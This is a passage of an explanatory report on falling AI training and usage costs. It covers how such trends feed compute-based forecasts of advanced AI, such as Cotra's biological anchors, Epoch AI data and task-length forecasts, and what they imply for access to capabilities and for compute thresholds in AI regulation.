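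The best later networks have reached a top-1 accuracy of about 91%, an error of 9%. If methods had not improved, cutting the error from 11.5% to 9% would take 31 times as much compute with an exponent of 14, and nine times as much with an exponent of 9. Later networks have not settled which prediction is right, because checking requires their training costs, and Thompson and colleagues found that many papers give no computational details. Stanford HAI also reported that nine of the ten record-holding systems across the benchmarks in its 2022 report had trained on extra data, so their results don't lie on a curve for a fixed training set.

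### When an extension is defensible

The error formula gives a rough limit on how far ahead a cost curve can be extended. When a forecast extends more years ahead than the record covers, uncertainty about the rate of decline becomes the larger source of error. For a technology with a K of 0.28, a record of sixteen yearly changes reduces the typical error of a five-year forecast to a factor of about two. The ImageNet price record has four yearly changes, and no AI training contest has run for close to sixteen years.

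The prices also have to measure the same thing throughout. ImageNet's last price comes from a contest with different rules, and the GPT-2 series changed its test of quality between 2024 and 2026. In a long record, a change in the measure that shifted prices by a factor of 1.5 would hardly matter, but these records are short, and the whole fall between March 2020 and 2021 was only 1.6-fold.

Extending a fitted cost curve also assumes that effort will continue at about its past level, so it is partly a forecast of how many people will keep trying. The NanoGPT record started falling again after a flat half-year because people had kept working on it, while DAWNBench's price series ended when the contest closed. The number of recent entries is therefore worth checking before the fitted rate.

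It is easier to judge how far a price is above its floor. Ten halvings would cut the cost of a $1 million training run to about $1,000, still far above any minimum charge. They would cut the 2021 ImageNet price to less than half a cent, too little to pay for one pass through the data.

Few tasks meet all of these conditions. Million-dollar training runs could still get much cheaper, but they have no long record of competing prices. The cheap tasks with detailed records are often close to their minimum cost.

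## How forecasts of advanced AI use these curves

Most compute-based forecasts of advanced AI combine the rising cost of the largest training runs with the falling cost of a fixed result. They do this with a quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Training compute is the money spent multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys, so:

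**effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency**

Effective compute grows 4.8-fold if a developer doubles its budget, chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.7.

### The 7.5-million-fold estimate

Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They got this figure by multiplying the 300,000-fold growth in actual compute by 25, the factor by which ShuffleNet had reduced ImageNet training compute by 2018.

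Most of that growth came from higher spending and from using more chips at once. If chips double in efficiency every two years, they improve eightfold in six years, which leaves a factor of 37,500 for those two causes. On a log scale, that factor is two-thirds of the total, and better methods contribute a fifth.

The product depends on Hernandez and Brown's estimate of how much more compute a team would have needed to match the models of 2018 using the methods of 2012. This hypothetical team may enlarge its networks, collect the extra data they need and do some tuning, but not invent new methods. Running that test would be too expensive, so Hernandez and Brown take the factor of 25 from small networks that matched AlexNet and apply it to much larger systems built for other tasks, such as AlphaZero and OpenAI Five.

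Hernandez and Brown suspect that their estimate of a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency is too low, partly because they measured a 60-fold gain in translation. They call this part more speculative than the rest of their work, and decline to forecast whether the trends will continue.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI". In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution, and more specifically software that makes the economy grow ten times faster.

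Cotra began with the compute needed to train such a system using 2020 methods. Nobody knows this number, so she based her guesses on biology, such as the computing capacity of a human brain or all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she combined six of these guesses into one probability distribution, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

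She then projected three trends. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists the values:

- The compute requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.
- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years from 2025.
- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years until 2040 and more slowly after that, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

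Spending and the price of compute determine how many FLOP a developer can afford each year. The model compares this number with the distribution of compute requirements, which it lowers over time to account for better methods. The share of the distribution that a developer can afford in a given year is the probability that enough compute is available. Cotra's best guesses gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and her overall median date for transformative AI was 2050.

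Cotra's main source for the first trend was the ImageNet result. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints the passage, in which she starts from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time. She also had a colleague's summary of Katja Grace's 2013 review, which suggested 13 to 36 months. She then lengthened the halving time for two reasons. Researchers can test ideas directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. A transformative model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

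Cotra's adjustment lowered the annual gain from 1.7 times to between 1.2 and 1.4 times. Between 2020 and 2050, the compute requirement would halve 22.5 times at the ImageNet rate but only 12 times at one halving every 2.5 years, and the two results differ by a factor of about 1,400. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other and expected many readers to change it.

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, partly because of hardware. Her 2020 estimate assumed V100 chips at public rental prices and a utilisation of one-third. According to Hadshar, Cotra noted that the A100 was two to three times as powerful, that large companies paid a third to a half as much, and that utilisation had risen to about half. Together, these changes mean a dollar buys 6 to 14 times as much computation. A change in her target mattered more. She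 had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world soon afterwards.

A reader of Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years. The reader compared this with the 16-month ImageNet figure and with newer data that reportedly suggested a one-year doubling time.

### The cost of the largest runs

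Historical data also exist for Cotra's spending input. In 2023, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 notable systems published between 2009 and 2022. He divided each system's training compute by the FLOP that a dollar of hardware bought, assuming 35% utilisation and a two-year life for the chips. The estimated cost grew about 3.1-fold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude).

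For the 25 systems that used unusually large amounts of compute, training costs have grown by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year since 2015, or 1.6-fold. Cottier explains that this group starts with extreme early cases, including AlphaGo Zero, which make later growth look slow. He adds that the difference in growth rates can't last, because the average system would soon cost more than the largest ones.

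The two rates lead to different forecasts of when a single run will cost $233 billion, or 1% of GDP. Extending the faster rate from the most expensive run in Cottier's data, which cost $3.27 million, gives 2032. Cottier's own best guess is 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. It uses the slower rate and starts from a cost of $380 million in 2025.

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier and his colleagues later estimated that training costs grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million in 2023 becomes $1.3 billion in 2027 and reaches $233 billion in 2033. The new estimate is closer to the simple extrapolation Cottier had set aside than to his earlier best guess.

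### A worked arrival date

Suppose a capability would take an illustrative 10^31 FLOP to train with the methods of mid-2026. Suppose also that the largest budget is $1 billion and that a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, roughly what an H100 delivers at 40% utilisation and $1.40 an hour. The developer can then afford 10^27 FLOP, and training the capability would take 10,000 times that amount.

Let spending grow 2.4-fold a year until it reaches $233 billion, and price-performance 1.4-fold. As long as spending is below its limit, the wait is:

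**years = ln(10,000) ÷ ln(2.4 × 1.4 × yearly algorithmic gain)**

With an algorithmic gain of 1.7, this is 9.21 ÷ 1.74, or 5.3 years. The table shows the results for other gains and for a requirement 1,000 times larger.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Arrival if the requirement is 10^31 FLOP | Arrival if the requirement is 10^34 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2032 (5.9 years) | 2042 (15.9 years) |
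| 1.7 times | 2031 (5.3 years) | 2038 (12.3 years) |
| 2.5 times | 2030 (4.3 years) | 2035 (8.5 years) |
| 3 times | 2030 (4.0 years) | 2033 (7.4 years) |

For the smaller requirement, replacing the slowest algorithmic gain with the fastest brings the date forward by only two years, because rapidly growing budgets account for much of the progress. For the larger one, it brings the date forward by more than eight years, because spending reaches its limit after 6.2 years and all further progress must come from cheaper chips and better methods.

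The next table starts from the 5.3-year case and changes one input at a time. The spending range uses Cottier's two rates from 2023.

| Input | Range | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP | 1.3 to 12.3 |
| Yearly growth in spending | 3.1 to 1.6 times | 4.6 to 6.9 |
| Yearly algorithmic gain | 3 to 1.4 times | 4.0 to 5.9 |
| Yearly growth in price-performance | 1.5 to 1.3 times | 5.1 to 5.5 |

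The compute requirement affects the forecast date most. Varying it by six orders of magnitude, less than a third of the range in Cotra's model, moves the date by eleven years. Cost curves don't help estimate this requirement, so a forecaster who knew the ImageNet halving time exactly still couldn't tell whether the wait is one year or twelve.

### Which input threw Cotra's forecast off

Two later checks of Cotra's model found problems with different inputs. The first used a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model but kept her compute requirement.

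| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The model's median moved from 2050 to about 2090, and slower growth in spending was the biggest reason. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but the tournament asked them only about ImageNet, and Cotra herself expected algorithms to improve faster on ImageNet than on a transformative task.

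The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Hadshar reports that Epoch AI's estimates had already passed that figure in 2023. The superforecasters also thought transformative AI was much less likely than the 2090 date implies. They gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model gives about 35% using their inputs.

Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2025 John Crox compared older forecasts with Epoch AI's data. In Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to it, effective compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, but Crox put the growth at 10.7-fold. The older models were fairly close on spending and chip prices, but they assumed that algorithms improved by 30% a year, compared with 200% in Epoch AI's data.

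Those figures imply that actual compute grew about 2.8-fold a year in the older models, compared with 3.6-fold in the data. On a log scale, slower algorithmic progress in the older models accounts for about three-quarters of the total shortfall. A third of that algorithmic error comes from Cotra choosing a rate below the ImageNet one. The other two-thirds is the gap between the 1.7-fold a year that Hernandez and Brown measured on ImageNet and the 3-fold a year used for comparison. If Cotra had used the ImageNet rate unchanged, her forecast would still have been too slow by this standard.

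The two checks disagree because they substitute different numbers. The superforecasters differed from Cotra mainly on money, while Epoch AI's data differed mainly on algorithms. Crox also compared a forecast with another estimate rather than an observed fact. The threefold rate is uncertain and may be biased. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030. That date is only as reliable as those numbers and the guess at the requirement used in the model.

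### Models in which research drives progress

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a fixed rate over time. Davidson's model treats improvement as the product of research, and AI systems gradually take over part of that research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

Cunningham and colleagues start from a simple equation of this kind, which economists use for innovation in general. A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour:

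**improvement in A per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)**

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, L^λ ÷ A^β. If λ and β are both 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate unless research effort doubles too. Research effort would then have to grow steadily to keep the halving time at 16 months, and the halving time would lengthen if hiring slowed.

AI systems that do research act like extra labour. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this effect must be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining benchmark scores. Each one-point gain would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and they roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain and that the effect seems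 to be getting stronger.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is closer to Cotra's design. It combines investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and a compute requirement, and lets users adjust all four. It uses scaling laws instead of biology to set a bound on the requirement. Epoch AI presents the result as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation would predict.

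The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, also uses effective compute. In its model, AI systems speed up the research that improves algorithms. The group calculates the growth of effective compute from that research, the supply of human researchers and the supply of chips. In 2026 it added a further delay to the model, because developers have to train a new model before they benefit from most software improvements. The delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

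### Objections to the method

Critics of Cotra's algorithmic input object that ImageNet is a narrow and unusually well-studied task. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* overlooked this limitation when it assumed that the 16-month halving time might hold for machine learning in general. It calculated a 160-fold gain by the end of the decade and settled on a range of 100- to 1,000-fold. Its author later added a note expressing less confidence.

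The objection is sound, but it doesn't establish whether the rate should be raised or lowered. Cotra gave good reasons for expecting slower progress on a general task, but later estimates for language models showed faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues list three of these estimates. One is a threefold yearly gain for pretraining alone, and the other two are 3.5-fold and tenfold yearly gains for the whole process of building a model. Astral Codex Ten attributes the difference to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the measured ImageNet rate was nearly the same when the target was ResNet-50's accuracy.

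A second problem is that a cost curve for a fixed target only shows how the cost of an existing result falls. Transformative AI has not been built, so it has no initial training cost to measure a decline from. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing program, might have taken at least 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used to reach the same level at Go. A cost curve for Go would not include that saving, because nobody tried scaling up DQN to that level.

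The forecaster Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument against Cotra. He expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant because it would not fit on a smooth curve of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such break had happened by 2026 and that existing methods had continued to improve fairly predictably. This is some evidence that effective compute describes recent progress well. It doesn't show how much effective compute advanced AI needs, and to estimate that, the models still rely on guesses about brains, scaling laws or the opinions of their builders.

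Cotra also used single numbers for the rates at which algorithms improve and compute prices fall. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that this made the model overconfident, because both rates are uncertain and may change. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of advanced AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Using a range for each rate would have widened the forecast and shown earlier how much it depended on algorithmic progress.

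The most serious objection to long forecasts is that efficiency gains may come from growing compute budgets rather than the passage of time. The evidence that some methods save more compute at larger scales supports this. Research also requires compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments and other training. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers would lose both the larger runs at which some methods save more compute and the extra experiments that help find new methods.

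In the worked example, a capability that requires 10^34 FLOP arrives after 8.5 years if the algorithmic gain stays at 2.5 times a year. If the gain dropped to 1.5 times a year once spending reached its limit, the capability would take 10.1 years to arrive. The delay would be much longer for a larger requirement, because more of the wait would come after spending reached its limit.

The stronger incentive to save compute that Forethought describes might offset the loss, and so might AI systems that do enough of the research to make up for slower growth in chips. There is little data on either yet, because budgets have grown throughout the period that all these estimates cover.

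### From compute to task length

Several forecasts now extrapolate what AI systems can do instead of starting from a guess about how many FLOP a capability needs. They most often use METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a doubling time of 170 days to estimate that systems were four years from completing month-long tasks 80% of the time. That is about 8.6 doublings, which would take less than three years at one doubling every four months.

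Such forecasts can go out of date quickly. One forecaster predicted in January 2026 how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete that year, and by early March the prediction already looked too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls task length the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. The group's milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The new data suggested that the time horizon was doubling every four months rather than every 5.5. He also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one,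 after seeing how well Claude Opus 4.6 performed.

Using task length avoids guessing a FLOP requirement, but the forecaster has to guess a required task length instead. That guess is also uncertain, and Kokotajlo's fell by two-thirds in one quarter. In its next update, the AI Futures Project says it is unclear whether any finite task length corresponds to the milestone. Its members also disagree with others about how sharply the trend will bend upwards.

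The group now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. A simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so a forecast starting in mid-2026 puts the milestone in spring 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, reaching the milestone would take 44 months.

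The group's full model still uses effective compute to determine how fast capabilities grow, but the website now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index by default. The group explains that effective compute needs some measure of capability anyway, because "less compute for the same result" has no meaning until someone defines the result. It also finds the idea that a single amount of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". ImageNet accuracy defined the result clearly, though only for one narrow task.

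Forecasts based on task length, coding uplift and company revenue gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which makes him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods use the same projection of effective compute and he chose the parameters for each. The group says its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

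## From falling training cost to wider access

When training gets cheaper, more people can afford to build what only a few companies could build before, but those companies can also build something better for the same money. Pilz and colleagues present a simple model of how these two effects interact.

### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, a developer's budget *i* buys training compute *b*, and the compute produces performance *p*:

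**b = f_h(i)**

**p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))**

The function f_h is hardware price-performance, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Performance means a direct measurement, such as accuracy on ImageNet or a language model's loss. A capability is something useful, such as writing working code, that a model can do once its performance is high enough.

Because both functions improve over time, reaching a given level of performance takes a smaller budget, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also achieves higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

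The table illustrates this with three kinds of developer: companies that spend heavily to advance the frontier, firms with moderate budgets, and individuals or academic groups with small ones. Each is assigned a hypothetical budget, and the example capability would cost $1 billion to train with today's chips and methods. The cost of a fixed result falls 2.4-fold a year, the product of a 1.4-fold gain from hardware and the 1.7-fold gain measured at AlexNet level.

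| Budget per run | Wait until the capability is affordable | What the leader's $100 million run would cost today |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.7 years | $1 billion |
| $1 million | 8.0 years | $100 billion |
| $10,000 | 13.3 years | $10 trillion |

The individual gets the capability more than ten years after the leading company. By then, the leader's effective compute has grown by the same factor as everyone else's and is still 10,000 times the individual's, so it also reaches the next capability first. If a capability appears suddenly at some level of performance, the leader may be the only supplier for several years.

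The table understates the largest spender's lead because it holds budgets constant. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an increase of about fourfold a year. These figures cover all its compute, including what it uses to serve customers. If the largest budget in the table grew fourfold a year for two years while the others stayed the same, the firm with $1 million would need 8.5 years instead of 5.3 to match the leader's latest model.

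Large developers may also get more from each dollar. Some design their own chips, and they increasingly keep their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders must rediscover secret methods or wait for them to leak, so their costs fall more slowly than the leader's.

### When a ceiling lets others catch up

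Followers can close the gap if performance has a ceiling, because the performance effect then fades while the access effect continues. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Further efficiency gains could add almost nothing to the best programs, but they still helped everyone who had not yet reached 99%.

ImageNet probably has such a ceiling because each image has only one label. The best networks, at about 91% top-1 accuracy, may not get much better, but a developer with a small budget who starts from ResNet-50's 76% still has plenty of room to improve.

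The ceiling can also come from how a model is used. A voice-controlled device that needs to recognise twenty commands gets no better when its model learns rare words, so a company that only needs such a device can stop paying for frontier performance.

A developer can nearly match the leader's performance and still trail it commercially. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can win most of the profit. The leader may also have built its model into products that customers find hard to leave.

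### How long a $100 million capability stays expensive

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train, the upper end of what GPT-4 reportedly cost. It has to become 1,000 times cheaper before someone with $100,000 can afford it. The wait is:

**years = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1.4 × yearly algorithmic gain)**

The table repeats the calculation for two other budgets. The 16-fold and 60-fold rates are the MIRI researcher's median and weighted average for catch-up in language models.

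| Yearly algorithmic gain | $10 million | $100,000 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, hardware only | 6.8 years | 20.5 years | 34.2 years |
| 1.7 times (AlexNet level) | 2.7 years | 8.0 years | 13.3 years |
| 2.5 times | 1.8 years | 5.5 years | 9.2 years |
| 3 times | 1.6 years | 4.8 years | 8.0 years |
| 16 times | 0.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 60 times | 0.5 years | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |

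A planner who expects a dangerous capability to spread can't safely rely on the middle of this table. Suppose a government needs five years to build a defence. If only hardware improves, the defence would be ready well before the capability's cost falls to $100,000. If algorithms also gain 2.5-fold a year, it would be ready just in time, and if they gain 60-fold a year, it would be more than three years late.

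Preparation may also start late. Pilz and colleagues note that developers may not notice a dangerous capability until a model is in wide use. If noticing it takes a year, the 60-fold rate leaves less than seven months before a $100,000 budget is enough to train a model with that capability.

The AlexNet-level rate was measured with fixed training images, and a few very steep trends dominate the 60-fold rate, so neither is a good forecast for general-purpose models. It makes sense to start early on defences that would be useful at any of these rates, and to keep measuring how quickly followers catch up.

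The $100,000 covers only the training run, so the buyer also needs to know the method. If frontier developers kept all their algorithmic gains secret and nobody rediscovered them, outsiders would have to wait the 20 years shown in the hardware-only row.

### How quickly capabilities have spread

Capabilities have spread through released models much faster than most of the table suggests. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. The gap is 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI found a lag of three months and 7 points.

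For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 151.6. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had already passed that score in November 2025, with 153.5. The uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the average lag is more informative than the lag of any one model.

The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. A short lag on public benchmarks may partly reflect training on similar questions, so open models may be further behind on unfamiliar work.

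The slow fall in training cost can't explain these lags on its own. At 2.4-fold a year, the cost of a fixed result falls by only a quarter in four months, so a follower would still need three-quarters of the leader's budget. At the fastest rate in the table, the follower would need a little under a quarter of that budget. The companies releasing these models are well funded, and they seem to be catching up with much less compute than the leaders used.

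Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scores slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. Even if the Grok figure is ten times too high, Grok 4 took more than eight times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

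### Why copying is faster than re-training

The access effect counts only people who train a model themselves. Once a company releases a model's parameters, everyone else can skip the training. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, the price assumed in the earlier arrival-date calculation, Kimi K2.5's training run would cost about $6 million. Moonshot has already paid for that run, and a user with suitable hardware only has to download the parameters.

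Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the size of the top open models at around one terabyte. That takes about 22 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. Smaller models need even less hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models a single high-end gaming card could run trailed the frontier by about a year or less.

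Distillation still requires a training run, but makes that run cheaper. It needs only a stronger model's outputs, so keeping that model's parameters secret doesn't prevent distillation.

Paid access is the fastest route, because customers can use a new model on the day the developer launches it. They usually send requests to the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API) and pay for each token. The developer can refuse harmful requests or close an account, which it can't do after releasing the parameters. Pilz and colleagues therefore treat paid access and released parameters very differently, even though both give people a capability they couldn't afford to train. They also mention that a competitor or a state could steal the parameters.

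These routes make the four-month lag and the eight-year projection compatible. The projection estimates when somebody with $100,000 could train a model with the capability on their own, while the lag measures how soon anybody could get the capability from a company with a much larger budget. For most kinds of misuse, the lag matters more, unless developers stop releasing their models.

### The cost of using a model

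Once someone has a model, the cost of access is mostly the cost of running it. Like training cost, this cost falls for a fixed result and rises at the frontier. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both trends in *The Price of Progress* by multiplying the number of tokens models used on a benchmark by the token prices at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

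For example, if the price of running a model falls to a tenth, but a 1% improvement takes 100 times as much computation, the better result costs ten times as much as the old one did. Someone who always wants the best score therefore pays more, even though last year's score has become cheaper.

The five- to tenfold figure reflects several causes. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which leave little room for high profit margins because many companies can host them. After also adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found a gain of about threefold per year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense. The estimates are imprecise. For example, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the 90% interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold yearly fall.

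The price per token and the price per task can move in opposite directions:

**cost per task = price per token × tokens per task**

A task can cost more even when the price per token falls. If the price halves but a newer model writes five times as many tokens while reasoning, the task costs 2.5 times as much.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examines list prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The price of a given model fell only about 7% a year, but new models offered more capability at similar prices. After adjusting for capability, Zhu estimates that the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

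Half of the total price fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the central estimate shows no fall. The result depends on the benchmarks used to measure capability. Six of the nine that Zhu could test showed signs consistent with models having trained on the questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but slowed the estimated price fall, because it changed how far apart the models were on the capability scale.

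Other estimates show the price of use falling much faster. Zhu cites Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, who looked for the lowest price of reaching each level of performance across models and reasoning settings. They found that this price had fallen thirteenfold per year since 2023, a figure Epoch AI also gave in a September 2026 headline.

| What the estimate follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
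| List price of the same model, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 times |
| Price per token at equal capability, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Cost of reaching a given benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Cheapest way to reach a given level of performance | Since 2023 | 13 times |

A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months saves more than the market-wide index suggests, but that can't explain the whole difference between the studies. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token fell just 1.6-fold a year for the lower of two levels and 2.3-fold for the higher. The studies also cover different dates and levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on a set of difficult science questions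 but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Zhu's data can't show whether completed tasks got cheaper at equal capability. Tokens per task were measured only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those figures to every earlier month. Every resulting interval is consistent with either a fall or a rise in cost. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's thirteenfold estimate, so they neither support nor contradict it.

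Longer tasks also complicate the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord reports that as AI agents took on longer tasks, the tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years. That is roughly fivefold a year, enough to cancel a large fall in the price per token. Redwood Research replies that the cost per task rose because models completed longer tasks. At the task length where current models succeed half the time, they cost about 3% of what a human would, and this share has not increased.

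Both can be right, because a task that replaces a week of work can cost far more than one that replaces a minute and still be cheap for what it does. But access also depends on the total cost. A person with $20 may be able to use an old capability many times but not afford one long run of the newest agent. Large developers and governments can also run more copies of a model, or let it reason for longer, so equal access to the parameters doesn't give everyone equal use of them.

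### What falling costs do to compute thresholds

Some laws apply extra duties to developers who train models with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, training runs of those sizes would cost about $10 million and $100 million.

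A fixed threshold gets out of date as cheaper chips let more developers exceed it. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, a $100 million training run costs about $19 million after five years, and the law may then cover companies far behind the frontier. California limits this problem by reserving its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because models below the threshold become as capable as older models above it. This has already happened with the EU's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twice the threshold, and that Kimi K2.5 took just over half the threshold. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the capabilities index, and the original GPT-4 scores 126. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it couldn't identify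 such a model from training compute alone.

The number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability falls only as algorithms become more efficient, since a cheaper chip doesn't change that number. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 after 4.3 years if efficiency improved 1.7-fold a year, 2.1 years at threefold, and less than seven months at 60-fold.

Barnett argues that this could eventually leave governments unable to restrain AI development. The argument concerns a regime much stricter than current laws, in which states would prohibit training above a compute threshold, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and check that other states did the same. As algorithms improved, states would have to lower the threshold, and developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer chip were enough to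 train such a model, governments probably couldn't control AI development by restricting compute.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain that date is. A gaming card that sustained 10^14 FLOP per second would do about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, training would have to become about 32,000 times more efficient to finish on that card within a year. If cards got no faster, that would take 9.4 years at a threefold yearly gain and 2.5 years at a 60-fold yearly gain. In either case, the gains would have to continue for several more orders of magnitude, and the card might not have enough memory.

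Barnett classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since people can't unlearn a published method. The paper therefore recommends acting before anyone knows exactly where the point of no return is. Governments would track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places and develop ways to verify what chips are doing. The proposal would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, a restriction that would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large clusters.

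The argument for keeping compute thresholds depends on the performance effect. The largest training runs still benefit from every efficiency gain, so their developers will probably be the first to encounter new dangerous capabilities. A threshold that rises with the frontier can keep identifying those developers. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Such oversight could require these developers to test their models and warn governments before a capability spreads.

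This kind of threshold has to move in the opposite direction from Barnett's, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes. Suppose both start at 10^26 FLOP, and each year the largest training runs use four times as much compute and algorithms become three times as efficient. After two years, the threshold for identifying frontier developers should be 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, while the one for preventing today's capabilities should be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

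The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without new legislation, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year. Raising the threshold would keep the rules focused on a few large developers, but models below it would still get more capable. Regulators might also have little warning before frontier capabilities become widely available, since open-weight models now trail the frontier by about four months.

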